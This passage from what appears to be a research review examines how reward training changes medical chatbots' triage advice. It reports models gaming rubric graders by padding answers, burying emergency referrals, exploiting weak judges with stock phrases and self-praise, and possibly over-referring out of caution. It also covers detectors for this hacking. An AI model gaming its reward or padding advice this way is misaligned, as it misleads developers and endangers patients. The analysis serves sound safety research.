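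Training on a wider range of questions seems to help. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues held total compute constant and increased the number of different questions from 1,000 to 20,000. The HealthBench-Hard score rose with every increase, and most of the gain came between 1,000 and 5,000 questions. Wang and colleagues also saw steady gains with more data. Their small model's score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 after training on about 2,000 conversations, and to 37.3 after 28,000.

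These gains are large, but they do not show that the most important advice improved, because both the training and the tests rewarded rubric coverage.

### Whole consultations

Both of these methods reward one reply at a time, but the fact that decides a disposition may emerge only after several questions. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) rewarded whole consultations instead. They started from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which exchanged up to 60 messages with a patient simulated by another instance of the same model. It could also use software tools up to eight times to record details such as a diagnosis, an urgency level and a management plan.

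One simulated patient is a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips who says she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if the agent asks. The drug is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago and which can cause swelling that blocks the airway. In the published consultation, the agent checked her breathing first, later got the name of the drug, and recorded that she needed emergency care.

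Training used about 57,000 cases. Most were general telehealth consultations, and about 15% of the training mix were cases like this one, with a hidden fact. Another 2% had adversarial patients, who might play down the symptoms of a heart attack, blame them on something harmless and resist advice to call an ambulance. After each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the conversation and the agent's records. Management made up a third of the main score and diagnosis two-ninths, and the rest was divided among history-taking, communication, documentation and style. The grader then subtracted penalties for dangerous errors.

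Physicians compared the trained model with its starting model on 97 cases designed by clinicians, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 85 cases (87.6%) and the starting model in 10, and had no preference in 2. The 95% interval for the trained model's share is about 80% to 93%. These preferences are better evidence than the automated scores, because the physicians' judgements were not used in the reward.

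The physicians preferred the trained model most strongly for complete information gathering, favouring it 90.7% of the time. Thoroughness is useful in triage, but it may also have made the trained model easy to recognise, since its consultations averaged 19.9 turns on the team's standard test cases, compared with 16.8 for the starting model. Some reviewers may also prefer a longer history. Cancer specialists who reviewed a different set of consultations noted that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a patient and lead to incomplete replies.

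Tests of diagnosis gave weaker results. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, an outside test in which the model questions a simulated patient, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% and from 53.5% to 60.0%. Either increase could be due to chance. The model improved more clearly on a test that follows patients over three visits, where its automated score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%.

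Automated scores probably overstate the improvement. Liévin and colleagues compared physicians' preferences with a language model's grades for the same 97 cases. The trained model's median advantage in the grades was 0.61 points on a five-point scale in cases where physicians preferred it, and still 0.31 points in the 12 cases where they did not. The team suggests that training against similar graders caused this bias.

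Physicians found 99 of 100 simulated encounters realistic, but every patient in these tests was a language model, and none had an illness that bad advice could make worse. The simulations covered only English-speaking patients in the US who communicated by text.

### Escalation

Wang and colleagues report separate scores for the HealthBench-Hard conversations about emergency referrals and for those in which the model needs to ask for missing context.

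| Training conversations | Emergency referrals | Seeking context | All of HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| About 2,000 | 39.9 | 37.8 | 27.5 |
| About 8,000 | 44.6 | 49.1 | 33.6 |
| About 28,000 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 37.3 |

The gain in the referral score is one of the largest in the study. The final score of 51.6 covers everything the rubrics ask for in those conversations, so it is not the percentage of emergencies the model referred, and part of the gain can come from better explanations. The model's completeness score rose from 0.8 to 48.9 over the same training, which suggests that covering more points accounts for much of the gain. Its communication score fell. The referral score also does not distinguish missed emergencies from needless referrals.

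The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1 as judge, training on about 8,000 conversations raised the referral score by 35 points. In another comparison with the same amount of data and GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score rose by about 21 points, from 6.6 to 28.0.

Baichuan-M2, a larger Chinese medical model, also learned from simulated patients and model-written criteria. It scored 45.6 on emergency referrals in the same test. Wang and colleagues give no score for the model it started from, so this result does not show how much reward training contributed. Liévin and colleagues report that its successor, Baichuan-M3, receives separate rewards for questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making a diagnosis. These four stages do not include choosing a disposition.

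The rise in safety and ethics scores that Lyu and colleagues report is even harder to interpret as better escalation. Baichuan-M2 had the highest HealthBench-Hard score in their comparison but scored only 63.8 on safety and ethics, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-4B. The two tests evidently measure different things, and neither measures how often a model misses an emergency.

Liévin and colleagues measured triage more directly, on 200 standard and 200 adversarial cases kept out of training. An urgency rating of at least 4 out of 5 means the timing and place of care were appropriate, with at most minor room for improvement. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

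| Measure | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency rating of at least 4, standard cases | 93.5% (89.9–96.5) | 98.5% (96.5–100) |
| Urgency rating of at least 4, adversarial cases | 90.0% (86.0–93.5) | 96.5% (94.0–98.5) |
| Missed an essential question, adversarial cases | 65.5% (59.0–72.0) | 43.5% (37.0–50.0) |
| Missed a red flag, adversarial cases | 45.5% (39.0–52.5) | 31.5% (25.5–38.0) |
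| Under-triaged, adversarial cases | 4.0% (1.5–7.0) | 4.5% (2.0–7.5) |

The rate of missed red flags fell by 14 percentage points after reward training, a relative reduction of 31%. The automated grader that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so they mainly show that the model learned what the grader rewarded, as Liévin and colleagues acknowledge. Even by that measure, the trained model missed a red flag in almost a third of the adversarial cases.

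Training did not reduce under-triage, which was already rare. The model under-triaged 8 of the 200 adversarial patients before training and 9 after. The reward may also have done little to discourage it. The specific penalty for under-triage applied only to adversarial cases, a small part of the training. Under-triage and a missed red flag each carried a 3-point penalty, but the total penalty was capped at 3, so under-triaging a patient added nothing once the model had missed a red flag for that patient.

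The improvement in urgency ratings on adversarial cases must therefore have another source. The number of these cases rated below 4 fell from 20 before training to 7 after. At most 8 of the original 20 involved under-triage as the grader defined it. In the other 12 or more, the agent may have recommended care that was too urgent, given vague timing, or recommended care slightly too late while still meeting the minimum urgency set for the case. Less over-triage could explain much of the improvement, but Liévin and colleagues do not report an over-triage rate.

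The trained agent missed a red flag in 63 adversarial cases but under-triaged only 9 patients, so in at least 54 cases it recorded a sufficient level of urgency despite missing a red flag. Some of those red flags, such as signs of abuse, may not have affected how quickly the patient needed care. A less favourable explanation is that the agent recommended urgent care whenever it was unsure, which would produce the same pattern.

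That strategy risked fairly little reward. A needless emergency referral had no specific penalty, though it could lower the urgency rating, which was worth at most 0.2 of the 3 points in the main score, and the other management ratings, which were worth another 0.8. Under-triaging an adversarial patient could bring 3 points in penalties alone.

Tests outside the training setting show little clear change in triage. On 299 cases designed by clinicians, the average urgency rating rose from 4.74 to 4.80 out of 5, which could be chance, but the rating before training was already so close to the maximum that it had little room to improve. The safety rating rose from 4.73 to 4.80, a statistically clear gain, but the scoring rules counted an unnecessary emergency referral as safe. In 300 cancer cases, the trained model scored higher on safety and triage in 11.1% and lower in 6.8%, a difference that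 could also be chance.

Physicians compared the safety of the two models' management plans. They preferred the trained model's plan in 41 cases and the starting model's in 3, and rated the two equal in 53. This supports the view that training made the advice safer overall, but the physicians did not rate urgency separately, so it does not show whether the trained model missed fewer emergencies.

The disposition in these tests is what the agent records for a clinician, which can differ from what it tells the patient. For example, the agent recorded that the woman with swollen lips needed emergency care but told her that a provider would be with her shortly. The reward subtracts 2 points if an agent reveals its clinician-facing plan during the conversation, which makes sense where a clinician is waiting to take over. The agent can also write a separate summary for the patient. But a consumer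 chatbot trained this way might choose the right disposition without stating it clearly in the chat.

Another consultation shows the tension between asking questions and acting quickly. A 64-year-old man had trouble speaking twice that morning, which suggested a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The starting model asked one set of questions about his symptoms, ended the conversation, and then recorded high blood pressure, diabetes and medication that he had never mentioned.

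The trained model asked a patient about his illnesses, medicines and family history over about ten turns before directing him to the emergency department. The reviewing physician preferred the history it took and its plan, but asked whether it would be better to send such a patient to hospital immediately. An agent could do both by telling him to get emergency help first, then asking the remaining questions while he waits for transport.

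### Consistency

Lyu and colleagues state that physicians' supervision makes triage and escalation more consistent, and they offer this as one explanation for the higher HealthBench scores. Neither their results nor their appendices include a measure of consistency. The appendices define levels of urgency and give the instructions used to write criteria, but they do not report repeated answers to the same case or answers before and after an irrelevant change to it.

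The claim is plausible because the physicians clarified vague criteria, which can reward different advice for similar patients. But 111 physicians worked on the criteria one question at a time, so advice for similar patients could still be judged by different standards. The shared principles seem more likely to produce a single standard. For example, when an emergency cannot be ruled out, the guidance calls for targeted questions and clear conditions for seeking urgent care.

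The model trained with physician-revised criteria scored lower on safety and ethics (81.7) than the one trained with draft criteria (85.3). The score does not measure consistency and the gap may be noise, so this result does not disprove the claim. A direct test would compare how often the two models change their dispositions when the same urgent questions are repeated or reworded.

A higher average score does not guarantee more repeatable answers. In the adversarial cases used by Liévin and colleagues, the share with an urgency rating of at least 4 rose from 90.0% to 96.5% after training. Repeatability probably improved too. But if the starting model failed the same cases every time and the trained model's errors were random, the share of cases with ratings of at least 4 on all of five runs would have fallen from 90% to 84%.

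Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring repeatability when they collected 40 answers per question from the starting model and from a trained one. The trained model's pass rates on individual criteria clustered at 100%, meaning that all or nearly all of its answers met those criteria. This suggests that training made the content of its answers more repeatable. The trained model also met more of the criteria at least once. But the analysis combined all the criteria, so it does not show whether the model gave the same disposition each time. It also did not test whether a patient's tone or sex would change the advice.

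Liévin and colleagues call their trained model's performance consistent across the three visits in the multi-visit test, where it scored 89.3%, 89.3% and 89.1%. Those scores are averages over 120 patients, so they could stay level even if the model handled the same patient well at one visit and badly at the next. The team also ran each of the 299 clinician-designed cases three times but published only average scores. They could measure repeatability directly, without new consultations, by reporting how often all three runs gave the same urgency level.

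## How reward training makes triage answers worse

A model can cover more of its rubric after training and still give patients worse advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports this result for Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions with an additive reward. On HealthBench, the model's rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness, scored on physician-consensus criteria that the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

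The fall is too consistent to be due to chance. Three separate training runs ended between 24.3 and 28.4, and the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Anyone who looked only at coverage, the score developers usually publish, would have concluded that training worked.

### What the worse answers look like

The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times as long as before training. In one emergency, it didn't tell the user to call 911 until 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words, into its answer. Someone in danger might have stopped reading before then.

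Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever." Physicians had written two criteria for the answer. It must recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or hiding the referral in a long text. It must also ask for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters and met neither criterion. A reply that asked the baby's age and listed the signs that a baby needs immediate care might have met both in a few lines.

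Two language models that compared the answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answers more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 136 of 300 pairs and the trained model's in 71, with no stable preference in the rest. The margin was wider for GPT-5.6-luna, which chose the untrained model's answer 229 times and the trained model's 16 times.

### Why the reward favours them

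When a reward adds up points from several criteria, a point for an easy criterion counts as much as a point for the decisive one. Qwen3-4B can easily remind someone to drink fluids, but it can't reliably decide who needs an ambulance. Training reinforces whatever raises the total, and the model can raise it fastest by meeting the easy criteria.

The researchers tested this explanation before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Deleting the sentence with the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. An answer with both edits would therefore score about 6 points higher than the original.

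Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, so the loss from deleting the key advice is hard to tell from noise. That loss may be so small partly because some of the original answers repeated the advice elsewhere or already failed the relevant criterion. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, which helps explain why the trained answers grew so long.

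### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers changed other parts of the training to see whether appropriateness would recover.

| Training with the additive reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
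| Moderate penalty for leaving the starting model | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong penalty for leaving the starting model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Cutting the answers by 42% hardly helped, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this does not fully rule out length as a cause. A model whose reward gave partial credit for whole groups of criteria provides better evidence. Its answers averaged 11,500 characters, almost as long as the standard model's, yet it scored 36.3 for appropriateness, 10 points higher. Something besides length must account for that difference.

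Scores fell with other judges too, but by different amounts. With GPT-5.6-luna as judge, the score fell from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. On the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 27.5% of verdicts before training and about 45% after. As in *Judging the Judges*, training had partly taught the model to write answers that suit one family of judges.

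The training material does not seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate high-scoring answers published with the same collection of rubrics, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those answers covered writing, science and general dialogue as well as medicine, so the two models did not learn from identical material. But the result shows that a model can learn from this kind of material without making its advice hard to find.

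The KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, restored most of the lost appropriateness only at its strongest setting. At that setting, coverage was only 1.8 points above the starting model's, so the penalty prevented the damage mostly by limiting what the model learned.

Tripling the weight of critical criteria also failed, probably because the decisive criterion still counted for too little. In the asthma rubric, tripling would only make the referral count as much as the other six criteria combined, and most rubrics in this study had 20 to 30 criteria.

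### Grouping the criteria

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the training method but changes how answers earn points. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes, planning tests and choosing a disposition. It rewrites each group as a short description. The judge then gives one verdict per group, and an answer earns the group's points only if it meets everything in the description.

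Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. A model can't recover those points by adding more material, as it could after a deduction under an additive reward.

The rubric for the asthma patient gave 10 points for sending him to the emergency department and 5 for each of six other criteria. Suppose these are split into two groups worth 20 points each. The referral group contains the referral and two related criteria: naming the signs that call for an ambulance and telling him to keep using his inhaler on the way. The other group contains the remaining four. The old 10-point deduction for advising him to wait until morning becomes the failure clause of the referral group.

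| Answer | Additive reward | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all seven criteria | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets everything except the referral | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| As above, and also advises him to wait | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Meets only the three criteria in the referral group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives the referral and nothing else | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only advises him to wait | 0 | 0 |

An answer that leaves out the referral now loses half the reward instead of a quarter, because it also earns nothing on the two related criteria. An answer with a complete referral and nothing else used to score lower than a thorough answer without a referral, and now the two score the same.

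The bare referral, "Go to the emergency department now", does worse. It is correct and possibly the most useful thing to tell a man who can't breathe, but it gets the same low score as advising him to wait. It also still scores half a point less than the thorough answer that never sends him to hospital. An answer that leaves out the referral loses no more points for telling him to wait.

Grouping encourages referral more strongly than the additive reward only if the model usually meets the other criteria in the referral's group. Adding the referral always raises the additive reward by 0.25. With two groups, it raises the reward by 0.50, but only if the answer also meets the two related criteria. If the model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently, the average gain is 0.50 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. If it meets each only half the time, the average gain is 0.125, half the gain under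 the additive reward. The break-even point is about 71% for each, so a developer should group the referral with criteria the model already meets reliably.

Large groups of criteria also produce more ties. When the researchers put all of a question's criteria into a single group, all eight answers earned the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, and the model learned nothing from those sets. For triage, a developer could instead make the referral a condition for any reward and let the other criteria add up as before. An answer with only the referral would then earn 0.25, and any answer without it would earn 0.

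One of the paper's rubrics, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, combines 32 criteria into four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. The 59-point group covers getting urgent care. An answer that earns none of these points can still get 75% of the reward by explaining possible causes, describing the likely tests and writing clearly. An answer also loses all 59 points if it doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking, so one that sends the user to hospital immediately but omits this instruction scores no higher for urgency than one that treats the pain as minor.

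### How much the remedy recovers

Training with groups and failure clauses gave an appropriateness score of 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the additive reward, and coverage rose slightly further, to 35.0. The grouped reward did better in all three pairs of runs, by 7.7 to 15.5 points. For the 8B model, appropriateness was 45.8 with the grouped reward and 29.5 with the additive one. The 4B model's answer about the baby's fever was now 5,277 characters long and met both physicians' criteria.

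Most of the gain did not depend on the details of the method. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave a score of 34.9, and removing most of the failure clauses from the full method gave 34.5. Using a judge that read the whole list and returned one overall score gave 36.7. In all these versions, no single criterion earns points on its own, so strict all-or-nothing groups may be unnecessary.

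The edited answers show where the full method helps and where it does not.

| Edit to the answer | Additive reward | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A needless test now lowers the score noticeably, but deleting the key advice still lowers it by only 2.2 points, which a model could regain by naming one item. For triage, this is the most worrying number in the study, because the method was supposed to stop a model from sacrificing the decision that matters for points elsewhere.

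The remedy also leaves appropriateness 17 points below the starting model. The researchers explain that the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material still earns reward, and the answers still average 9,800 characters. They also describe the gap as a trade-off, since the starting model scores well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that omit most of what the rubrics require. The first explanation fits the edited answers. The second is a less convincing reason to accept the gap, because the model trained by imitation scored higher than the starting model on both appropriateness and the full HealthBench.

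Appropriateness rose further, to 43.1, when every rubric gained a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. The researchers do not count this as part of their method because the criterion is so close to what the test measures. It also did nothing to protect the key advice, as deleting that advice lowered the score by only 0.2 points. The criterion mainly penalised clutter. The training judge failed 54.0% of the original answers on it, 57.1% after they lost their key sentence and 81.7% after they gained extra rubric terms.

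All the appropriateness scores come from a language model applying physicians' criteria. In a separate check against physicians' own verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.65 on emergency-referral criteria, the same as the average physician. Over all criteria, it scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. That is reassuring, but the check did not include the very long answers that reward training produces, and clinicians did not grade those answers. Without a rubric, the judges disagreed about whether the remedy is better than no training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained with groups, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model.

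The consensus criteria also cover much more than emergencies, including communication and uncertainty, so the study doesn't show how many more patients would be under-triaged. It does show that reward training can make models bury or weaken urgent advice.

### Weak and strong judges

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions with two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of criteria, compared with 92.1% for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

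Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak judge.

Training with the weak judge still improved the model. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then fell to 0.36 while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and ended at 0.277. It lost about a fifth of its gain by those figures, although the paper's text reports a quarter. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

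The judges made three types of mistakes, which were about equally common. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer didn't state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Any of these mistakes could let an answer pass a referral criterion without telling the patient to seek care immediately. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, with almost the same proportion of each type.

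Training with a strong judge did not make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and safety by only 0.15. The comparison probably favoured the starting model somewhat, because the panel had instructions to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, the overall decline was much smaller (0.24 points) and safety did not fall.

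Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in answer quality to rubrics that mostly list what an answer should contain. About 90% of the points in their rubrics were for including something, and less than 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the decline to adding up the scores for each criterion. Its results support both explanations. Keeping the additive reward but including one more criterion, for relevance, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the existing criteria did (8.9).

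### Warning signs during training

Appropriateness can fall early in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its training and tested the model every 50 steps. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so a developer who runs an independent test only at the end would find the problem long after most of the fall. With the grouped reward, the score was still 50.3 at step 50, though it later dropped to 35.3.

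The most direct warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent judge's score stalls. Getting that score requires running three leading models on every criterion, which is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a cheaper signal. The model writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer as the model learns what the rubrics require.

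With the weak judge, the likelihoods stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. With the strong judge, the likelihoods kept converging to the end, even though the panel preferred the starting model when the panel judged without a rubric. Tracking convergence can therefore show that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

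To test methods for detecting reward hacking, researchers need to know when the hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known fault in the reward for this purpose. They gave Qwen3-4B a bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself, and recorded the ordinary score separately. They dated the start of hacking to when the bonus began to raise the reward and the feature became common among high-scoring answers.

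In training on HealthBench, the model began to exploit the judge's preference for warm closing phrases at step 68 and for a stock phrase such as "feel free" at step 91. It took 460 steps to exploit a preference for self-praise and never exploited one for a particular format. The model discovered features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. Many good medical answers include advice to see a doctor, so a judge that gave this advice too much credit would probably also be exploited early. The damage was sometimes large, as when training with the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while normal training raised it to 47.4.

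Wang, Hao and colleagues then built a detector, a language-model agent that compares answers from different stages of training without access to the hidden scores. It found the hacking in all six runs where it occurred, three of them medical and three on another task. Its estimates of the step at which the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average, and each search cost about five cents. Simpler monitors, which examined a few answers at a time without comparing stages, missed the hacking in all three medical runs but found it in the other three.

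These results are promising for stock phrases and self-praise, but they do not show whether the agent would notice worse triage. Every scored run contained hacking, so the comparison cannot measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent might also miss a referral that moves from the first sentence to the twentieth, because the move adds no new phrase to detect. A developer could check for this delay by measuring how much text comes before the first instruction to seek emergency care.

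People can also check a model's answers during training. *Doctor-R1* (2025), a paper on a model trained to question patients, reports that reviewers read about 50 high-reward consultations a day. Early in training, they found the model repeating sympathetic remarks to raise its empathy score while giving little information. The reward also included vetoes for serious errors, which work much like failure clauses. For triage, reviewers should make sure the sample includes emergencies, since a random 50 may contain only one or two.

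### Whether training can teach a model to escalate everyone

A reward can also push a model towards sending everyone to hospital. Suppose the model earns points for referring emergencies but loses none for referring mild cases needlessly. Training then favours referral in emergencies and pushes in neither direction in mild cases. If the patients' messages look alike, the model will learn to refer them all, even if only one in a hundred has an emergency.

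Failure clauses can have the same fault. In the car accident rubric, the emergency group fails if the answer treats the situation as non-urgent, which is right for abdominal pain after a crash. The rubric for the man with a mild sore throat needs the opposite clause, one that cancels the points if the answer sends him to the emergency department. Training a model only on clauses against delay gives it no incentive to avoid unnecessary emergency referrals.

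There is some indirect evidence that training pushes models this way. Recommending a needless high-risk test carried no penalty under the additive reward. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, safety disclaimers increased more than any other kind of content. Before training, the model met 25.6% of the criteria that required them, and afterwards it met 60.4%. On HealthBench, the figure rose from 45.4% to 56.2%. But a typical disclaimer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider, which is very different from sending everyone to an emergency department. The rubrics also included criteria for these disclaimers, so some of the increase may be an improvement.

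Diagnostic models have learned a similar kind of overcaution. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models added rare diseases to every case because this occasionally earned points, and gave vague diagnoses that matched many diseases. The researchers penalized diagnoses that contradicted the case or were broad enough to match most of a list of similar but wrong diagnoses. A triage reward could similarly penalize answers that treat emergencies and mild cases resembling them the same way.

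Reward training can also make an agent worse at low-risk cases without making it better at high-risk ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), an agent that had learned from biased examples handled high-risk cases badly. Two reward methods did not fix this, and one of them made the agent ask too many questions and do worse on benign and moderate cases. In a separate test on repeat prescription requests, the model trained only to imitate examples handled high-risk cases best, ahead of both reward-trained versions.

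None of these results measures how often models make needless emergency referrals before and after training. The closest evidence from whole consultations comes from the *ResidencyRL* agent, which often missed red flags but still recorded enough urgency. Routine overcaution could produce this pattern, so blanket escalation is a plausible result of one-sided rewards, but nobody has shown how often it happens. The fall in appropriateness does not show whether needless referrals increased, because an answer can be inappropriate either by being alarmist or by burying the referral.

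Yamin and colleagues' method for recovering a model's cost ratio could measure such a drift. A developer would apply it at several points in training, on the same mix of emergencies and mild cases. If the model's risk estimates for mild cases rise, it has learned to overstate danger. If the estimates stay the same but the model refers more people, its referral threshold has fallen. A lower threshold may improve a model that referred too few people, as long as training stops near the chosen cost ratio.

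## Comparing a trained model with its starting model and with simpler remedies

A developer who suspects that training has only made a model more cautious can check by giving the starting model and the trained model the same cases. The developer can also use those cases to test whether a simpler change, such as giving the starting model a written guideline, would have worked as well.

### A before-and-after test

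Suppose clinicians label 200 new cases, half of them emergencies and half mild cases that resemble them. A tester prepares eight versions of each case, including the original. Four versions change only something that should not matter: the wording, the patient's tone, the patient's name, or the presence of a harmless extra sentence. The other three change the facts so that the correct disposition changes. Each adds a different red flag to a mild case, or replaces the finding that made an emergency urgent with a harmless one. Each model answers every version five times, each time in a new conversation, which makes 200 × 8 × 5 = 8,000 answers per model.

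The repeated runs give the baseline for the flip rate, and the three relevant changes test the response to red flags.

The cases and scoring criteria should be new to the trained model, and the judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they affect both sets of answers equally. Reward training can make the effects unequal, because a model may learn to write answers that one family of judges overrates. Clinicians should therefore also grade a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

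Kaplan studied general tendencies, such as whether a model complies with harmful requests, but several of Kaplan's precautions also suit triage. One is to test an unchanged model twice and compare its answers. On a set of 180 questions, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so on a similar test, a change of that size after training would be weak evidence that training had changed the model's behavior.

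Another precaution is to train a control model, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. Kaplan compared models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with one fine-tuned on correct advice about the same questions. For triage, the control could be a copy trained for just as long but without the referral criteria in the reward. If it improved as much as the main model, the referral criteria did not cause the improvement. The developer should also train each version several times with different random seeds, since a single run may be unusually good or bad.

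The test also has to use the reasoning setting that patients will get. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful. The trained model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Kaplan caused this damage deliberately, but a service that tests a model with reasoning on and deploys it with reasoning off could miss accidental damage in the same way.

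### Why 8,000 answers are not 8,000 observations

Each case produces 40 answers, which tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose 20% of the 8,000 answers are wrong. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 8,000), or 0.45 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be 20% plus or minus 0.9 points.

Now suppose that errors on the same case have a correlation of 0.5. The number of answers must then be divided by

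1 + (40 − 1) × 0.5 = 20.5,

which leaves the equivalent of about 390 independent answers. The interval widens to plus or minus 4.0 points. Running each version 50 times instead of five would cost ten times as much and narrow it only to 3.9 points, while doubling the number of cases would narrow it to 2.8.

A tester can resample cases to get the right interval without knowing the correlation. A program draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each case it draws. It calculates the difference between the two models, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related answers because treating repeated answers as independent understates the error.

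The triage study by Wong and Wong shows how much the method of calculating an interval matters. The 95% interval for the weighted kappa of their retrieval system, described below, was 0.901 to 0.904 across five runs, but 0.840 to 0.920 when they resampled patients. The two are not strictly comparable, because the wider interval uses three bands of urgency instead of five levels. But the narrow interval mainly shows that the system gives similar results each time it is run on the same 236 patients, and a hospital needs to know how it would perform on other patients.

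Both models should answer the same cases so that the tester can compare them case by case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this paired comparison. In the example, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points if the models answered different cases, but about 1.6 points if they answered the same cases and their error rates on individual cases had a correlation of 0.7.

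Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which is the change a test would detect 80% of the time. Here that is about 4.4 points. If the test found no difference, the 90% interval would still include changes of up to 2.6 points in either direction, and the developer should report that figure instead of claiming that nothing changed.

Testing several remedies at once makes a false difference more likely. Five systems make ten pairs, and ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for whether any of the systems differ, which gives the same answer as the paired test when only two systems are compared. *evalci* compares every pair and applies a stricter standard to each, so that a developer cannot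 report only the most flattering comparison.

### When fewer flips come from more referrals

In a hypothetical example, training lowers the flip rate from 12% to 7% but raises over-triage from 15% to 40%. The table below, also hypothetical, shows how a model could produce these changes without any improvement in judgement. Its risk estimates stay the same, but its referral threshold falls from 50% to 10%. Each case has two wordings, and a flip means that they lead to different dispositions.

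| Cases | Estimated risk in the two wordings | Referred at a 50% threshold | Referred at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 mild | 3% and 5% | Neither | Neither |
| 14 mild | 8% and 12% | Neither | One |
| 18 mild | 20% and 30% | Neither | Both |
| 15 mild | 60% and 70% | Both | Both |
| 5 emergencies | 4% and 6% | Neither | Neither |
| 24 emergencies | 45% and 55% | One | Both |
| 71 emergencies | 80% and 90% | Both | Both |

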